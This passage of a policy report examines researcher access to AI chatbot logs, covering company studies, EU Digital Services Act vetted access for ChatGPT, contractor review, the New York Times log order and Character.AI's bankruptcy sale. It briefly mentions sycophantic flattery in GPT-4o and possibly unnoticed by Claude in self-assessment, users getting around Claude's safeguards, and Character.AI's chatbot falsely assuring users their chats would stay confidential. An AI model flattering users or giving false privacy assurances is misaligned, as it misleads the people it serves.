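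Very heavy use was associated with more signs of emotional dependence in both studies. The randomised study could test the effects of voice, but it couldn't show that heavy use caused dependence because participants largely decided for themselves how much to use ChatGPT. Combining the two studies is still a good design for safety research, because the logs show how common a behaviour is and participants can say how they are doing. But this was one collaboration between two institutions, and other researchers couldn't apply to repeat it with different questions, as economists can now do through the Exchange.

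### How far outsiders can check the results

Besides offering scale and privacy, analysis inside a company can draw on random samples, which include people who would never join a study. Companies also have some reason to do this analysis well, because they need accurate figures to improve their products.

Critics object that companies release only what suits them. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," Anka Reuel of Stanford University told Guo in *We still don't know how people are really using AI*. Tamkin and colleagues themselves note that competition discourages companies from publishing usage data. Anthropic's pilot partly answers this objection, since outsiders chose the questions and can publish unwelcome answers. But Anthropic selected those outsiders, and it removed or edited groups that described how users got around Claude's safeguards. These groups accounted for less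 than 5% of the conversations in each study. Withholding them was reasonable, although they would have interested safety researchers more than most of the rest.

Outsiders can choose the questions without being able to check the answers. Anthropic's partners tested their questions on WildChat first because they could read those conversations and see whether Claude had sorted them correctly. Some questions that worked on WildChat then produced misleading groups on real Claude conversations. Anthropic removed all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected the wording had misled the model. Anthropic's own teams would normally revise a question many times over several weeks, but outsiders would have needed a privacy review of each version, which would have taken too long.

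OpenAI checked its categories on WildChat as well, by comparing the model's labels with human ones, and it published labels for 100,000 WildChat messages. Anyone can repeat the comparison, but it doesn't show how well the labels fit private conversations. Clio's published accuracy has a similar limit, since Anthropic tested it on topics and not on judgements about Claude's behaviour or users' feelings. In those cases Claude is also assessing its own conversations, and it may not recognise its own flattery.

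Company staff can check the labels by reading a sample of conversations. Chatterji and colleagues note that Anthropic did this for an Economic Index study, with 100 conversations flagged for review and 100 chosen at random. Outsiders have to compare the published figures with logs from other sources. Reuel and her colleagues built the AI Observatory for this purpose, with 24,521 conversations from about 5,000 people in seven existing collections. Donated histories have already shown details that can be lost in OpenAI's broad topic categories. Such collections can test claims about common uses, but 5,000 people are far too few to check OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis.

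## ChatGPT under the EU's Digital Services Act

OpenAI and Anthropic decided themselves which outsiders got access and what they could see. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, a public authority can make that decision instead. In August 2026 the European Commission placed ChatGPT under the strictest part of the law, which requires companies to give approved researchers unpublished data. OpenAI must comply from January 2027. It is unclear whether the requirement covers the private conversations that safety researchers most want.

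### Why ChatGPT counts as a search engine

The strictest duties apply only to services that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning they reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU, about a tenth of its population. ChatGPT became a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI must now assess and reduce the risks ChatGPT creates, including those to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being.

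ChatGPT's search feature easily passed the threshold, averaging 159.1 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to 31 March 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission* (2026). OpenAI had reported 120.4 million in October 2025. No AI chatbot had received such a designation before, according to the same article.

Whether ChatGPT legally counts as a search engine was a harder question. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and that returns results in any format. ChatGPT writes an answer where Google traditionally listed links. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), published six months before the decision, argues that "any format" covers a written answer, though no court had yet applied the definition to generative AI. The Commission reached the same result, calling ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies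 as a search engine because it can search the web while responding to users.

### Two kinds of access

Article 40 of the DSA, whose text appears in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, gives researchers two ways to get data.

Under paragraph 12, researchers can ask the company directly for data that is publicly accessible on its interface. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and need it for research on systemic risks in the EU. They don't have to work for a university. The company must provide the data without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible.

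For social media this can mean millions of public posts, but most of what people write to ChatGPT is private. Researchers might ask for conversations users have shared through links, but OpenAI could fairly reply that these aren't all publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface.

Paragraph 4 covers non-public data. A national authority must approve the researchers and their project before it orders the company to give them access. Researchers approved this way are called "vetted researchers". They can use the data only to study systemic risks in the EU or to assess what the company has done to reduce them. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure. This delegated act, which supplements the DSA with detailed rules, has been in force since 29 October 2025.

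### A request for conversations about suicide

Suppose a university in Vienna wants to know how often ChatGPT responds badly to people who write about suicide. The university asks for de-identified conversations from the past six months in which users in the EU mention suicide.

To qualify, researchers need to belong to a research organisation, which can include a civil-society group that does scientific research for a public-interest mission, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025). Coimisiún na Meán is the Irish media regulator, which handles requests for ChatGPT data because the service is established in Ireland. Researchers also have to publish their results free of charge and be independent of commercial interests, and disclosing such an interest isn't enough. A team that had accepted free credits from OpenAI, as the Stanford researchers did for their study of delusions,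 might have to explain why it was still independent.

The study's subject should also qualify. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) list the systemic risks in Article 34(1) of the DSA, which include serious negative consequences for people's physical and mental well-being. The university could also present its study as an assessment of OpenAI's safeguards, since Article 40 covers research on how well a company reduces these risks.

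Coimisiún na Meán accepts requests for any type of data that meets the legal conditions. The delegated act's examples include people's engagement histories, content moderation records and the results of tests on new features. The Vienna team could therefore ask for OpenAI's safety flags and a list of changes to the model, neither of which seems to be in users' exports. OpenAI must publish a catalogue of its data, but researchers can also request data that isn't listed.

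Even so, OpenAI might offer statistics instead of conversations. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data", and argues that platforms take advantage of this by interpreting it to mean aggregated, anonymised datasets. OpenAI can withhold conversations from the economists in its voluntary research programme, but under Article 40 the regulator decides what the researchers need.

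The team must also show that its request is necessary and proportionate. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, researchers first have to consider whether public data would be enough. Public data would not be enough here, because people seldom publish their worst conversations.

It is harder to justify asking for every conversation. If OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% of weekly users held in the EU, up to 240,000 of ChatGPT's search users there could show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a single week. The team needs far fewer. Suppose it receives 2,000 conversations, chosen at random from different users, and finds that ChatGPT responded badly in 10% of them. The margin of error, at the usual 95% confidence, is

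1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 2,000) ≈ 0.013

so the true rate among the conversations it sampled from is probably between 8.7% and 11.3%. Four times as many conversations would only halve the margin, and the regulator could reasonably ask why the extra 6,000 people should have theirs read.

If OpenAI's detector misses people who write about "going to sleep for good", the random sample of 2,000 won't include them. The team should ask for a second sample, drawn with a broader list of phrases, and read it to see what the detector missed. The team may also need some users' earlier conversations for context. Those histories would make people easier to identify, so the team should request them for only a small group and explain why single conversations aren't enough.

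### Does the designation cover private chats?

The request could still fail if the Commission designated only ChatGPT's search function. Asking ChatGPT about tomorrow's train strike is using a search engine in the ordinary sense, but telling it about suicidal thoughts probably isn't.

OpenAI has good arguments for a narrow reading. The 159.1 million people who put ChatGPT over the threshold are users of its search feature, and the legal definition of a search engine refers to searching websites. Verfassungsblog supported designation, but part of its legal argument depends on separating search from ChatGPT's other features.

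Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, observe that the decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They consider this consistent with earlier decisions and give the example of Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging service. But the example seems to help OpenAI, since private messages are the part of Snapchat most like a private chat with ChatGPT.

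However, ChatGPT combines its functions more closely than Snapchat does. A user can write about suicidal thoughts for an hour before ChatGPT searches the web for a local helpline in the same conversation. Researchers can't judge whether the search result was a good answer without reading the earlier messages, so it would be odd to give them access only to the result.

Article 34 also requires OpenAI to assess risks from the design or functioning of its service "and its related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a related system. If it is, research on private chats would qualify under Article 40(4), which refers to the risks in Article 34(1), even if the chats aren't part of the search engine. The European Commission said that the designation lets it investigate "where applicable, any related system", but didn't name the chat function.

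OpenAI could answer that a related system is one the search engine needs to work, such as the software that chooses and ranks sources. If sharing a model with the search engine were enough, the designation could extend to OpenAI's coding tools, which have little to do with searching for information. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that Article 34 would still allow scrutiny of how the model selects and presents information even if the chat function isn't a related system. This scrutiny would be more useful for studying which newspapers ChatGPT cites than how it talks to people in despair.

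The case for access is strong for conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web at least once, and uncertain for the rest. The Vienna team could therefore apply separately for each group, since Coimisiún na Meán sets no express limit on the number of applications. A dispute about the second application would then be less likely to delay the first. But the first group alone would be a poor basis for conclusions about ChatGPT as a whole. If people rarely trigger a search when confiding in the chatbot, that group would leave out many of the conversations that worry researchers most.

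### From the application to the data

The team applies through an online portal, either to Austria's Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority responsible for the DSA, or directly to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The Irish regulator expects many applications and encourages researchers in the EU to apply through the coordinator in their own country. The Austrian authority would first assess the application and then pass it on to the Irish regulator, which makes the final decision either way.

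If Coimisiún na Meán approves an application, it sends OpenAI a "reasoned request", an order that sets the start and end dates for access and the security conditions. The regulator also publishes a summary, so other researchers can learn what has succeeded.

Access to conversations about suicide would probably require a secure environment, where researchers could analyse the text but not take it away. OpenAI or another organisation could run it. The operator must record who accesses the data and provide enough computing power for the project. OpenAI can't add its own rules about deletion or which standard analytical tools the researchers use.

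OpenAI has 15 days to ask for changes and can do so on only two grounds. It can say that it doesn't have access to the data, which might be true of chats it has already deleted. Or it can say that access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. In both cases it must propose an alternative. Under the delegated act, commercial considerations may justify stricter conditions but not an automatic refusal.

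Users' privacy isn't one of the two grounds, although OpenAI could try to present private chats as confidential information. The regulator has to weigh users' interests itself when it sets the conditions of access. If OpenAI believes the researchers have no right to any data, for example because private chats fall outside the designation, it may have to appeal in Ireland as soon as it receives the request, according to the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*.

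| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application | Coimisiún na Meán | 80 working days, or longer if it gives reasons |
| Ask for changes | OpenAI | 15 days |
| Decide on the changes | Coimisiún na Meán | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation | OpenAI | 5 working days |
| Choose a mediator and begin | Both | 20 working days |
| Mediate | Both | At most 40 working days |

If everyone used all the time allowed, these steps would take 145 working days plus 30 calendar days, or about 33 weeks. An application made on 4 January 2027 would finish mediation in late August, or in September once public holidays are counted. The regulator can refuse to take part in mediation, which would save up to three months. OpenAI would have to pay for the mediation. It could also go to court at any stage, and the delegated act sets no time limit for judges.

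Once the team has access, it can't show the data to journal reviewers or to colleagues who weren't named in the application. Adding a doctoral student or running a second study of the same conversations requires a new application. These rules protect users, but they make the results hard to check, because another university would have to go through the whole procedure to repeat the analysis.

The team also couldn't use this route to compare ChatGPT with Claude or Character.AI, because Article 40 applies only to designated services. Companion chatbots may have too few users to meet the threshold and still pose a greater risk to each user.

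### Users who never consented

The people whose conversations the Vienna team receives won't have agreed to take part. The GDPR doesn't require their consent, which is only one of several legal grounds for using personal data. Another is compliance with a legal obligation, and under the delegated act, a company that hands over data in response to a reasoned request is meeting one. The GDPR has stricter rules for health data, which includes suicidal thoughts, but these rules allow exceptions for substantial public interest and scientific research.

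The researchers need their own legal basis, which can be a task in the public interest or legitimate interests, provided that users' rights don't outweigh them. They must also show that they have assessed the risks, for instance in a data protection impact assessment. Coimisiún na Meán can consult the data protection authorities before it decides. Removing names wouldn't exempt the researchers from these requirements, because a conversation that someone could still trace to its writer remains personal data.

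Users have little say in whether their chats are shared. The GDPR's right to object doesn't apply when a company is meeting a legal obligation, and the delegated act makes no exception for people who have told OpenAI not to train models on their chats. Researchers would normally have to inform users, but the GDPR waives this for research where it would take disproportionate effort. Contacting 2,000 people whose names the team has deliberately not received would probably qualify. A user could find the published summary of the request, but she couldn't tell whether her conversations were in the sample.

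The argument for proceeding without consent is that a study of volunteers could miss many people in crisis. Doctors and statisticians already use some health records without asking each patient, under similar safeguards. An independent authority must also approve every project, which gives users more protection than they have when a provider studies their chats for its own purposes.

However, participants in Tran and colleagues' experiment objected most to sharing without users' knowledge. If users learned from a newspaper that academics were reading conversations about suicide, some might stop writing about it, which would do the most harm to those who have nobody else to talk to.

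The case for giving researchers access is stronger than the case against, but only for a small sample in a secure environment, and only after OpenAI has told users clearly that such studies can happen. The regulator could also let people opt out. That would bring back some selection bias, though probably much less than in a study that relies on volunteers.

### How Article 40 has worked so far

Researchers were supposed to be able to request non-public data starting on 17 February 2024. The research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch applied that day for data about chatbots and the European elections, but the delegated act didn't come into force for another 20 months. In the first week after it did, the group tried again, requesting data about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google puts above its search results. In *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, AlgorithmWatch explains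 that it wanted to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many just read the summary.

It is unclear whether AlgorithmWatch's application was approved. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in September 2026 that the group was already using its vetted access, but AlgorithmWatch's own account describes only the application. Matheson, writing some time after February 2026, reported that Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, had not yet issued any reasoned requests and had reportedly rejected one application. Since Google's EU headquarters is also in Ireland, AlgorithmWatch can't have had its data by then. Either the regulator approved the request in the following months, or Vermeulen and Lemoine mistook the application for an approval.

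The longer record on access to public data is discouraging. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, describes inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor data in the first year. It also warns that many responsibilities under the vetted route fall on the Irish regulator, because most of the large platforms are in Ireland. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) likewise reports significant legal, technical and organisational barriers.

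The Commission has opened proceedings against X, Meta, TikTok and AliExpress, partly over suspected failures to give researchers access to public data. The case against X shows how long enforcement can take. In July 2024 the Commission preliminarily found that X was denying researchers this access, and in December 2025 it fined the company €120 million, partly for that reason. It accepted X's plan to comply on 16 July 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). X then had six months to carry out the plan, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). If X meets the deadline, researchers will have waited two and a half years for access since the preliminary findings.

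OpenAI may be more cooperative than X, and it could be fined more than €120 million, because DSA fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. But private conversations are far more sensitive than public posts, so OpenAI has better reasons to object and the regulator has more reason to be cautious. The first request for private conversations will probably end up in court.

The United States has no federal law that gives researchers a comparable right. The closest proposal is the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which senators first put forward in 2021. It would have let approved researchers request data from large social media platforms, but Congress hasn't passed it.

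The European Commission is reviewing the DSA, and on 4 December 2026 it gave the public six weeks to comment on how the law has worked (Scott, 2026, *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*). Comments close in mid-January 2027, within weeks of ChatGPT's new duties taking effect, so researchers won't yet be able to say how OpenAI responds to a request.

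## Access that users did not choose: contractors, courts and a bankruptcy sale

While researchers wait to learn whether EU law covers private ChatGPT conversations, others have obtained chat logs without asking the users. OpenAI pays contractors to read some conversations, a US court ordered it to give 20 million more to newspapers' lawyers, and Character.AI is selling its users' chats along with its app. None of this access was for research, but users may have heard about it by the time a university asks for their logs. If they refuse the university, others may still obtain their chats.

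### Contractors who read ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts and rate the replies, as Cox reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026). The contractors sometimes see whole conversations. Internal documents show that they are training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human-like. Safety researchers share both aims, and OpenAI had good reason to have people read more of ChatGPT's replies after the April 2025 GPT-4o update made it more flattering.

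The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information before they read the chats. It uses a model called Privacy Filter, which OpenAI says can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when the context is limited. Constantin (2026) writes in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that reviewers can also see a summary of ChatGPT's memories of the user above the prompt. The summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live.

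The summary makes the review more intrusive than reading a single chat. A reviewer reading a request for a recipe might also learn of an illness the user mentioned months earlier, because ChatGPT's memory notes can include health information.

Cox asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. The company didn't answer until after publication, when it pointed to a help page. In *Project Lily*, Cornelißen (2026) also traces the practice to OpenAI's help article on model training, and notes that nobody hacked anything, because human rating is a normal part of training language models. Other companies also have people review chats. Anthropic confirmed that it uses human review for users who switch the setting on, and Google states in Gemini that people review some saved chats. Meta told Fortune (2025) that contractors on some projects may see certain personal information.

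A help page is still a poor way to tell users something this important. One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users wouldn't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. This is one worker's impression, but the 2025 confusion over searchable shared links showed that people can misunderstand even a warning beside a checkbox.

EU law requires companies to inform people about who will receive their data. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on this duty in *EDPS v SRB*, a case about a banking authority that had replaced names with codes before sending people's comments to a consultancy. The Court held that the duty applies when an organisation collects the data, whether or not the recipient can identify anyone. OpenAI therefore can't withhold this information on the grounds that its contractors see no usernames. The ruling doesn't settle whether a help page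 is enough. The GDPR lets companies name categories of recipients, such as "service providers", and a regulator would have to decide whether such a label tells users that people may read their chats.

Users can tell OpenAI not to use their chats to improve its models. This should keep their chats out of Project Lily, but they would have to know that "improving the model" can involve a person reading what they wrote. It would also be hard to find out afterwards whether anyone had read a particular chat. A user in the EU could ask OpenAI who has received her data, but the answer might name only a contracting firm.

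### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times, other newspapers and many authors are suing OpenAI for training ChatGPT on their work without permission. In May 2025 the news organisations asked the court to stop OpenAI from deleting chats that might be evidence. The Times thought the logs might show people using ChatGPT to get around its paywall, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations*.

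OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, but Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to keep all deleted and temporary chats indefinitely. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises to users. *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* reports that District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection, suggesting that the user agreement allowed OpenAI to retain data for legal proceedings.

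| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2025 | Wang orders OpenAI to preserve the logs |
| June 2025 | Stein refuses to lift the order |
| 26 September 2025 | OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ends |
| 7 November 2025 | Wang orders OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations |
| Early December 2025 | Wang refuses to reconsider |
| 5 January 2026 | Stein upholds her decision |

A user who deleted a chat about her marriage on 1 June 2025 would have expected it to be gone by July, but OpenAI had to keep it until at least 26 September. OpenAI may have kept it longer, because in October the Times was still demanding that it keep certain data from April to September, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025).

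OpenAI told the public about the order in a post on 5 June. Users who read it could stop confiding in ChatGPT, but they couldn't make OpenAI erase chats they had already deleted.

### Twenty million conversations for a lawsuit

The second dispute was about what OpenAI had to hand over. The 20 million conversations were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The sample excluded chats from ChatGPT's business and education customers and from companies using the API, leaving only consumers' chats.

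OpenAI offered to search the sample for conversations involving the publishers' work and hand over only those. Wang rejected the offer and ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample. Analytics Insight's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Hand Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* reports that she considered the logs useful for assessing the alleged copying, the damages and OpenAI's defence of fair use, the US rule that permits some unlicensed use of copyrighted work. Conversations that reproduce no articles can still bear on that defence because they may show, for example, how often people use ChatGPT in place of a newspaper. A search could also miss replies that paraphrase an article.

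To protect users' privacy, Wang relied on a requirement that OpenAI de-identify the conversations and a protective order that limited their use. Analytics Insight adds that the logs were subject to an "attorneys' eyes only" condition, which would keep them from the newspapers' reporters and managers. OpenAI objected both in court and in a public post, *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025). A Times spokesperson replied that no user's privacy was at risk.

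Stein sided with Wang in January 2026, which obliged OpenAI to produce the full sample. He found that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). OpenAI had argued that she should have chosen the option least burdensome to users, but Stein noted that it cited no case law requiring this.

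The Times exaggerated when it said there was no risk, because software that removes names can leave enough detail to identify someone. But the chats were much better protected than the published Anthropic interviews. Lawyers in a copyright case have little reason to work out who wrote a chat, and a judge can punish them if they break the protective order.

Individual users couldn't realistically refuse, and they have no practical way to learn whether the lawyers have their chats. Wang described the sample as small compared with the "tens of billions" of logs OpenAI stores. If the sample included one in every thousand conversations, a heavy user with 461 conversations in the period, the average for InVivoGPT's donors, would have a 37% chance that at least one was included (1 − 0.999^461).

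### What the lawyers got and researchers can't

The newspapers' lawyers obtained a very large random sample of real conversations, which is almost exactly what safety researchers would like to have. If ChatGPT gave dangerous advice in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, the lawyers' sample would contain about 200 cases. At that rate, each of Anthropic's pilot studies, with about 250,000 conversations, would contain two or three cases, and the 138,000 donated conversations in InVivoGPT would contain one or two.

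OpenAI tells the economists in its research exchange that it won't share conversation data under any circumstances. The newspapers got chat logs through discovery, the process in US courts that lets each side in a lawsuit demand relevant evidence from the other. A researcher who wants to know how ChatGPT treats suicidal users, but has no lawsuit, has no such right. The newspapers can't freely share the logs with researchers either, because the protective order restricts them.

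The case weakens the argument that preparing chat logs for researchers is impractical. OpenAI de-identified 20 million conversations for its opponents, so it could presumably prepare 2,000 for a university. But the case doesn't show that researchers deserve the same access, because the court needed the evidence to decide a dispute and could supervise everyone who saw the logs. Arguing that users have already lost their privacy doesn't help the researchers' case either, since users didn't choose to lose it.

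People who sue over harm can also expose their own chats. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* describes a teenager who sued four social media companies over addiction and mental health problems. The defence lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, including a question about his father's remark about a possible settlement. The Washington Post found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases over two years, and the true number is probably higher because much evidence never becomes public.

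This matters for studies like Stanford's, whose participants may have legal claims against a provider. When a participant donates her log, she creates a second copy that the other side in a lawsuit might try to obtain from the researchers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned in July 2025 that the company could have to produce users' most sensitive chats in a lawsuit. He called this "very screwed up" (Smith, 2025, *OpenAI is reading your conversations with ChatGPT*).

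### Character.AI's chats go to auction

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of its technology, which left the app, the AI models and the users' chats for another buyer. On 14 November, Character.AI chose an opening bid of $10 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm set up the day before, according to Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*. Character.AI later disclosed that the New York investment firm Octave Advisors was backing the bidder.

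The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale, which covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The buyer would get chats with "therapist" characters about self-harm and eating disorders, users' IP addresses, and Character.AI's risk scores for users it had flagged. Safety researchers would find such scores very useful.

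The states pointed to the statement in Character.AI's privacy policy that the company did not sell personal information for money. But the policy also allowed the company to transfer personal information if someone bought the business. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that the US Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous" and noted that Character.AI had updated it on 1 July, while looking for a buyer. When users asked the chatbot itself, it told them plainly that their conversations were confidential and that it wouldn't share anything without their permission.

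*Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, under the contract signed on 16 November, the court would have to approve the transfer of chats without anyone's further consent and couldn't impose duties on the buyer that the buyer hadn't accepted. Character.AI's privacy promises in the contract would lapse when the sale closed. The states complained that the buyer could ignore deletion requests and use the data however it liked. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Smalley that the old privacy policy would bind the buyer until users agreed to a new one.

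Smirks and Pangs won the December auction with a bid of over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The court still has to approve the sale, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI denies that it is selling user data to a data buyer. It says the data is moving with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, and that no under-18s' accounts or associated data will transfer.

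Character.AI has a point about continuity, because many users would be upset to lose years of conversations with a character, and a buyer can't run the service for them without their logs. But the buyer will also own the logs of people who stopped using the app long ago and didn't delete their accounts, and it doesn't need those logs to continue the service for current users.

Leaving minors' data out of the sale answers the states' most serious objection, though this depends on how the company identifies minors. A child who registered with a false birth date could look like an adult. A nineteen-year-old's account may contain chats she wrote at sixteen, and the announcement doesn't make clear whether those count as data from a user under 18. The sale also includes the AI models. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, points out that models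 can retain personal information from their training, so excluding children's chats doesn't necessarily remove what the models learned from them. The states asked the court to exclude models trained on sensitive data, and cited earlier cases in which US regulators had made companies destroy such models.

### What Character.AI's users could do about it

Character.AI told the public about the sale by posting the court's notice on its blog on 5 November, but the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) was hardly written for ordinary users. Anyone objecting had to file a written statement with the court in Delaware by 18 November, follow the bankruptcy rules and send copies to several law firms. The notice couldn't name Smirks and Pangs, which didn't yet exist. The signed contract became public on 16 November, which left people two days to read its 60 pages and object to the choice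 of bidder.

Deleting an account was more practical. Giella notes in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that Character.AI reminded users in October that they could delete their accounts or export their data. But the states say the sale plan gives people no way to delete their data before the transfer. Both could be true if the delete button still works but the plan doesn't guarantee that the company will finish erasing the data before the sale closes, which it expects around 31 December. Users would also have to give up every character and conversation to keep them from a new owner.

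The court appointed a consumer privacy ombudsman, Lucy Thomson, to represent users' interests. She advises the judge on how a sale would affect their privacy. This gives some protection to people who never heard about the case, although she can't refuse the sale on their behalf.

Users can find out who bought the company more easily than ChatGPT users can find out who read their chats. It will be harder to learn what the buyer does with the logs, particularly if it can resell them. Even passages that a donor redacted for Zhang and colleagues' study remain in the original chats on Character.AI's servers, and would pass to the buyer unless the donor has since deleted them or the company excludes her account.

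### Do people disclose less afterwards?

There is no direct evidence yet that any of these episodes has changed what people tell chatbots or made them less willing to donate their logs. The survey on sharing norms found that people dislike secret sharing, but participants rated invented scenarios, and a low rating doesn't show that anyone would write less.

The indirect evidence shows no sign of a large effect. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users when OpenAI wrote about the Times case in November 2025 and has more than 1.2 billion now. However, this growth doesn't rule out an effect, because people can keep using a chatbot for recipes but stop telling it about their marriage. The donors in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan had become more expressive by their latest months, which for many probably came after the preservation order. But few of them may have heard of a dispute in a New York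 court, and anyone it had frightened would have been less likely to donate.

Researchers could test whether learning about Project Lily makes people less likely to donate their logs. They could show half of the people they recruit a short, accurate account of the project before inviting them to donate, then compare how many in each half complete the donation. The donation rate in the University of Pennsylvania study was 27%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from that rate to 22%, researchers would need about 1,160 people in each group, or 2,320 in all, so a single study the size of the Pennsylvania one would be enough.

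## Proposals for an access system that users could trust

People who have heard that contractors, lawyers or a new owner can read their chats will want better terms from researchers. Four main proposals could provide them: a donation button inside the chatbot, a secure environment for approved researchers, a repository of harmful incidents, and an independent body that holds donated logs for many studies. They could also work together. For example, a user might click the button to donate her log to the independent body, which would let researchers analyse it in the secure environment.

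Most of the proposals do not specify who would be responsible for a leak, so the last column of this table follows the usual principle in data protection law that whoever decides how to use personal data is responsible for it.

| Proposal | Who would pay | Who would decide | Who would be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation button | The provider for the button, researchers for each study | The donor, after someone has vetted the researchers | The provider until the transfer, then the university |
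| Secure environment | Public funds or the provider | The data holder or a public authority | The operator for leaks, the researcher's institution for misuse |
| Adverse-event repository | Government, with providers paying for their own reporting | Lawmakers on what to report, a health authority on access | The authority for leaks, the provider for failing to report |
| Independent body | Public grants or a levy on providers | A board that includes donors | The body itself |

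### A donation button inside the chatbot

In 2024 Nicholas suggested that providers add an option such as "Share your data with researchers". A ChatGPT user would read what a study wanted and why, then approve the transfer. OpenAI would send her chats straight to the researchers through an API, which lets one program request data from another. She wouldn't have to wait up to a week for an export link, and she could revoke the researchers' access at any time.

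Researchers at New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics made a similar proposal in Tech Policy Press' *Beyond Red Teaming*. In more than a decade of collecting social media data, they had learned that easier donation produces better samples, since more people will give a Twitter handle than install a browser plug-in. A donation button would also work on phones, where researchers' own tools can collect very little. Their argument that chats raise fewer privacy concerns than social media feeds, because they contain nobody else's posts, was less convincing, since people tell chatbots a lot about their friends and families.

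The provider would still control what the button sends. Nicholas gave the example of an API that passes on users' prompts but not the model's replies, which would be useless for most safety research. An API that sends too much can put users' privacy at risk, as happened when the consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained millions of Facebook users' data through an app. He wanted providers to vet researchers under public rules, with neutral third parties helping to approve projects. Under his proposal, providers couldn't demand final approval of a paper or stop researchers from showing data to peer reviewers with safeguards in place.

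The timing of the request matters too. Wildemann and Ambach programmed their voting chatbot to ask for a donation only after at least two successful exchanges, so that people knew what they were supporting. In a safety study, this rule would miss users whose conversations went badly, so it would be better to invite people at random times.

Users could also set their preferences in advance. *Public AI Data Flywheel* describes a chat app in which people can keep chats temporary, contribute only to aggregate statistics, share chats with researchers, or publish selected ones. Separating sharing from publishing is useful because many people who would share their chats with researchers don't want them published. But the app includes users in the aggregate statistics by default, so some will contribute without having thought about it.

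No major provider seems to have built a button for donating chats to researchers. In 2024 ChatGPT was the only one of five leading chatbots that let users download their chats. Claude users have since donated their histories too, but researchers still have to organise the donations. The University of Sydney collects AI chats through its own web page. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* describes CANDOR, a system at Georgia Tech that lets donors choose the platforms, types of data and dates they share. Its developers plan to release the software.

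Other proposals from 2024 have made more progress. Providers now publish regular usage figures, and Anthropic has run outside researchers' questions on its own logs. But the United States still lacks the legal protection Nicholas wanted for researchers who collect chats with users' permission and without the company's. In 2021 Facebook shut down NYU's Ad Observer, a browser extension through which volunteers donated the political ads they saw. Facebook cited a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission as the reason, but the agency replied that the settlement didn't forbid the project and called the argument a pretext.

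### How a secure environment works

A good working example of a secure environment is OpenSAFELY, which University of Oxford researchers and software developers built for studying English health records. It covers the whole population's GP records, along with hospital and death records, according to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY in brief* (2025). A study goes through these steps:

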